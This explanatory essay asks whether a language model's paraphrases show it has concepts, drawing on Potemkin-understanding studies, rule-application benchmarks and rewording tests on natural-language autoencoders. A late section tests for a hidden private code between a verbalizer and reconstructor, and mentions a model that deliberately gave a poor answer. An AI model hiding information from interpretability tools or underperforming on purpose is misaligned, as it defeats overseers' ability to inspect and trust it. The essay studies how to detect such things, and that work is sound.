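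Researchers could also train a second verbalizer that writes in Turkish, but it would have a different weakness. Turkish requires a choice between "-dı" and "-mış", so this verbalizer would indicate how the speaker knew about the bite even when the English sentence leaves that open. A reader could then mistake a requirement of Turkish grammar for something the model had represented.

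## What does a good paraphrase show about a model's concepts?

A paraphrase restates a text in different words of the same language. Teachers use it to check understanding, because a pupil who can put a passage in their own words has presumably followed it. It is tempting to apply the same check to a language model. Suppose a user asks one to restate this sentence:

"The dog had bitten people before, so its owner was negligent in leaving the gate open."

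The model's answer is, "Because the dog had a history of biting, its owner failed to take reasonable care by not shutting the gate." This is accurate, and "failed to take reasonable care" is a good short explanation of "negligent". Whether this shows that the model has the concept of negligence depends on how else it could have produced the answer, and on what it takes to have a concept.

### Restating, recognising and applying

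Producing a paraphrase is only one of several things that people who understand a word can usually do.

| Ability | Test | A way to pass without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a paraphrase | Restate the sentence about the gate | Replace "negligent" with a phrase that often appears near it |
| Recognising a paraphrase | Does "The owner left the gate open on purpose" mean the same? | Compare the words for overall similarity |
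| Using the concept in new cases | A vet takes every precaution, but the dog dies. Was she negligent? | Recall a similar case from the training text |

Some paraphrases require no knowledge of what the words mean. Anyone who knows English grammar can turn "The blick dorved the tamp" into "The tamp was dorved by the blick". A model trained to predict text has also had many chances to learn that "failing to take reasonable care" can replace "negligent", because dictionaries and law textbooks often explain the word that way.

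These patterns sometimes change the meaning. "Everyone in the office speaks two languages" leaves open which languages each person speaks, while "Two languages are spoken by everyone in the office" suggests that they all speak the same two. A test with many sentences like this would be harder to pass just by applying the patterns, but few everyday requests for a paraphrase include such sentences.

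Other experiments separate abilities that usually go together in people. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) describes one by Qiu and colleagues that distinguishes proposing a rule from applying it, and one by Tyen and colleagues that distinguishes finding an error from correcting it once its location is known.

### Two accounts of having a concept

On one account, having a concept means drawing the right inferences with it. Someone who has the concept of negligence can infer that a negligent owner should have been more careful, but not that the owner wanted the dog to bite anyone. On another account, having a concept means being able to sort cases. Someone who has the concept of negligence can then classify the owner who left the gate open as negligent and the careful vet as not negligent.

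A man who thinks that anyone whose actions lead to harm has been negligent would call the vet negligent. He would also say she failed to take reasonable care, because he thinks the dog's death proves it. Since he misapplies both phrases in the same way, he can restate the sentence about the gate perfectly. On the sorting account, his paraphrase shows that he treats the two phrases alike, but not that he applies either to the right cases.

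A paraphrase shows a little more on the inferential account. Two sentences are paraphrases if each entails the other, so a correct paraphrase is evidence of two correct inferences. But the concept supports many others, such as from "Nobody could have foreseen the harm" to "Nobody was negligent", which this man would reject. It is unclear how many of these inferences someone has to get right to have the concept, and competent speakers disagree about some of them.

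The two accounts can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that models rely more than people do on verbal associations for abstract concepts, and that larger models are no closer to people in this respect. If those associations guide a model's inferences, its concepts differ from ours on the inferential account. They could still be the same on the sorting account if the model sorts cases as we do.

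### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can apply the concepts they define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyming scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The table shows how often they made mistakes with concepts they had defined correctly.

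| Task | Example | Wrong answers overall | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Generation | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% | 29% to 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report a classification rate of 0.55 rather than 0.28 because they doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. It halves the rates for all three tasks, but according to the paper's table, only the classification rate had been doubled.

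### Why exams for people may not work for models

Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to argue that exams designed for people can mislead us about models. No exam includes every possible question about a concept, but a few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will both define haiku incorrectly and write them incorrectly.

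The paper treats each way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to valid examples and 0 to invalid ones. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct function would get all right. This table shows how a single question could be a keystone for haiku. The last two rows are invented.

| Understanding of "haiku" | Defines it as 5-7-5 | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Rejects a 5-8-5 poem |
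|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks it is 5-8-5 | No | No | No |
| Thinks any three lines will do | No | Yes | No |
| Knows the definition but accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | No |

The definition alone identifies who understands haiku if only the first three rows are possible, but not if the last row is possible too. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from the models' error rates that models can also misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

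One definition is a very short test, so the researchers also tried requiring several correct classifications before counting a concept as understood. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on ten further questions.

### A wrong concept or no stable concept?

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like someone who thinks all harm is negligence, or it might have no consistent idea of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether the text was an example. A model with a consistent mistake should accept its own examples.

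GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted themselves about 30% of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. The paper's claim that models have incoherent concepts therefore fits some models much better than others. A model could achieve a low rate by always writing easy examples, so a low rate doesn't prove that it has a good concept.

In another test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded their own answers. For example, one model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. On average, the grades were wrong 31% of the time. o3-mini's grades were wrong 33% of the time, although it hardly ever contradicted itself in the other test, so the two tests can't be measuring quite the same thing.

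### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness is that no people took the tests. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. The blog post's author replies that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them, but doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, players choose their moves at random with certain probabilities. The model had to invent a game in which one player's best probability was a specified number. A student who understood the idea could still get the arithmetic wrong.

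For the psychological biases, the models judged whether the writers of Reddit posts showed biases such as "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people are more selfish than oneself. An answer counted as correct if at least two of three psychologists had chosen it. Competent readers can disagree about such posts, so even an expert might not score 100%.

These objections don't explain why the models fail on simpler cases, such as the broken rhyme. The study gives good reason not to assume that a model that can define a concept can also apply it, but it doesn't establish that no person would show the same pattern.

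### Do newer models still have the problem?

The models in that study are now old. Research from 2026 doesn't repeat the same tests, but several studies examine related abilities.

A correct definition is a kind of paraphrase. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested whether models can recognise one. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing some words. All five models were better at spotting false definitions than at accepting correct ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the correct definitions were probably in the models' training data and the changes were subtle. GPT-5.2 and most of the others looked for reasons to reject a definition and sometimes invented them. Claude Opus 4.6 was too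 lenient, often identifying a problem but accepting the definition anyway.

A model that rejected every definition would catch all the false ones, so these models' success with false definitions is weak evidence of understanding. Some of the changes were also easy to spot. One false definition of an ontology begins "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects", which sounds wrong even to someone who has never heard of ontologies.

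Other studies test the use of a rule or a piece of knowledge:

- *KLEAR* (2026) gave eight models questions in Korean that drew on the same knowledge but were increasingly hard to apply it to. When the researchers supplied that knowledge, seven of the models got at least 83% right at the middle level, but scores at the hardest level ranged from 63% to 94%. Explaining how to apply the knowledge raised the scores at the hardest level by another 3 to 15 percentage points.
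- *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) used puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule and apply it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one case for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.
- *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested rules with nested exceptions, such as "unless" clauses that have exceptions of their own. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right in one section. A prompt designed to help lowered its score to 44, mostly because the model now found that rules were satisfied when they weren't.

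Getting all ten cases right is a demanding standard. Someone who understood a rule but made a careless mistake in 5% of cases would get all ten right only about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Qwen3.5-27B got about 63% of cases right on average. If its correct answers had been spread randomly across the puzzles, it would have gotten all ten cases right in only about 1% of them. It therefore seems to apply some rules reliably and others only occasionally.

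Newer models apply many concepts well, but they still do worse when applying a rule takes more steps. These results can change quickly. A month after Claude Opus 4.6 missed those seven cases, the model available under the same name got most of them right.

### Do people show the same gap?

People can know something without being able to act on it. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. For example, a person can learn every rule of swimming from a book and still sink. People can also do something without being able to explain it, as most native English speakers use "a" and "the" correctly but couldn't state the rules.

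*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) uses Ryle's distinction to describe two older, smaller models. In simulated markets where competitors choose their locations, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in up to a third of cases, depending on the instructions, but followed it in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and with one set of instructions it both described and followed the right strategy in 26% of cases. The paper's table still gives a gap of 15% there, presumably because the cases where the model described the right strategy weren't always the ones where it followed it.

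So people and models both show a gap, but its pattern might distinguish them. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and models gave for an earlier set of puzzles like those in *ConceptARC at Scale*. Both people and models sometimes reached the right answer with a rule that the puzzle's designers hadn't intended. Models used words about objects noticeably less often in these rules than in the intended ones, but people didn't. This somewhat supports Mancoridis and colleagues' view that people and models go wrong in different ways.

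*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared 100 adults with models on the same pairs of riddles, and reports that people reason from a riddle's wording, though they tend to take it literally. A similar comparison would settle much of the argument about Potemkin understanding. Researchers could ask people to define the 32 concepts, then give those who succeeded the same tasks as the models. People's mistakes would matter more than their scores. If people who could define a haiku then accepted poems with any number of syllables, the last row of the haiku table would describe a human misunderstanding too.

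### Rewording an NLA's explanations

In these studies, the models produced or judged the wording. In experiments with NLAs, researchers instead reworded a text and measured whether this changed how another system used it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code between the two halves of an NLA by rewriting the verbalizer's explanations in five ways and measuring how much the FVE fell.

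| Change to the explanation | What it keeps | Fall in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Put its points in a different order | All the claims | Small |
| Paraphrase it | All the claims, in other English words | Small |
| Translate it into French | All the claims, in almost entirely different words | Small |
| Rewrite it to be coherent | Claims that don't contradict each other | Substantial |
| Condense it to two or three sentences | The main claims | Substantial |

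For the first three changes, the loss didn't grow as training went on. These results make a code based on particular words unlikely and support the claim that the reconstructor uses the explanations' ordinary meaning, or at least something that competent translation preserves.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the information that condensing and tidying remove. This is plausible, but the coherence result is odd, because deleting contradictions made the reconstruction worse even though contradictory claims can't both be true. Perhaps when an explanation places an event at two different universities, both mentions are evidence that the text is about some university, and removing one weakens that evidence.

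The rewording tests show that the reconstruction holds up when the wording changes. They don't show whether it responds to changes in meaning, because none of them changes the meaning while keeping the topic and most of the words. A reconstructor that used only the topic would also do well on French text. In other experiments, making a single claim in an explanation false barely affected the reconstruction.

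Three short explanations would test both properties together:

1. The dog bit the man.
2. Le chien a mordu l'homme. (The French translation.)
3. The man bit the dog.

If the reconstructor uses the full meaning, the activation it builds from the original sentence should be closer to the one it builds from the French sentence than to the one it builds from the swap. If it uses mainly the English words, the original's activation should be closer to the swap's. If it uses only the topic, all three activations would be close together.

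### Rewording the question

Activation oracles answer questions, so the wording of a question can affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their verbalizers to answer questions and found that simple rewording shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction.

In one test, a model had deliberately given a poor answer for safety reasons. An oracle was asked either "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Only the second question suggests an answer, so the two aren't true paraphrases, and part of the shift in the oracle's answers may be a reasonable response to a different question. But a suggestion can also lead an oracle to answer without evidence from the activation. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

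These oracles were trained on only a narrow set of questions, so the shift may be smaller for better ones. Researchers can check for it by asking each question in several ways, including one that suggests the wrong answer. If an oracle answers yes both to "Does the model represent the dog as the biter?" and to the same question about the man, neither answer is evidence about the activation.

### Ranking the evidence

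A good paraphrase is some evidence that a model has a concept, but other tests rule out more of the ways a model could succeed without the concept. The table applies four of these tests to "The dog bit the man", starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What the model does | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Restates the sentence as "The man was bitten by the dog" | A rule for forming passives, which also works for "dorved" |
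| Minimal pairs | Accepts the passive, but rejects "The man bit the dog" and "The dog did not bite the man" | Correct grammar without any idea of what biting is |
| Transfer to new cases | Judges that a dog whose teeth broke the skin of a man's hand bit him, but that a dog that only tugged his sleeve didn't | Many separate mechanisms, or memories of similar cases |
| Intervention | After researchers make the man the biter in its activations, says that the dog needs a vet and restates the sentence as "The dog was bitten by the man" | A state that plays the right role here, but perhaps not for other animals or other verbs |

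In terms of the earlier odds calculation, a system without the concept is less likely to pass each test than the one before it. This order assumes each test is done well. For example, fifty varied new cases would be better evidence than an intervention that only made the word "vet" more likely.

How much the middle rows matter also depends on which of the two accounts of concepts is used. The cases with the hand and the sleeve test sorting directly. To test inference, researchers could ask whether the man might need a bandage (yes), whether the dog must have touched him (yes), and whether it must have meant to hurt him (no).

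An intervention can test whether the same internal state supports several of these abilities. McCoy and colleagues' interventions already suggest that GPT-OSS uses information about roles when it rewrites a sentence. If they intervened in the same way on a sentence about a bite and then asked the model who needed a bandage, they could find out whether it also uses that information to reason about the event.
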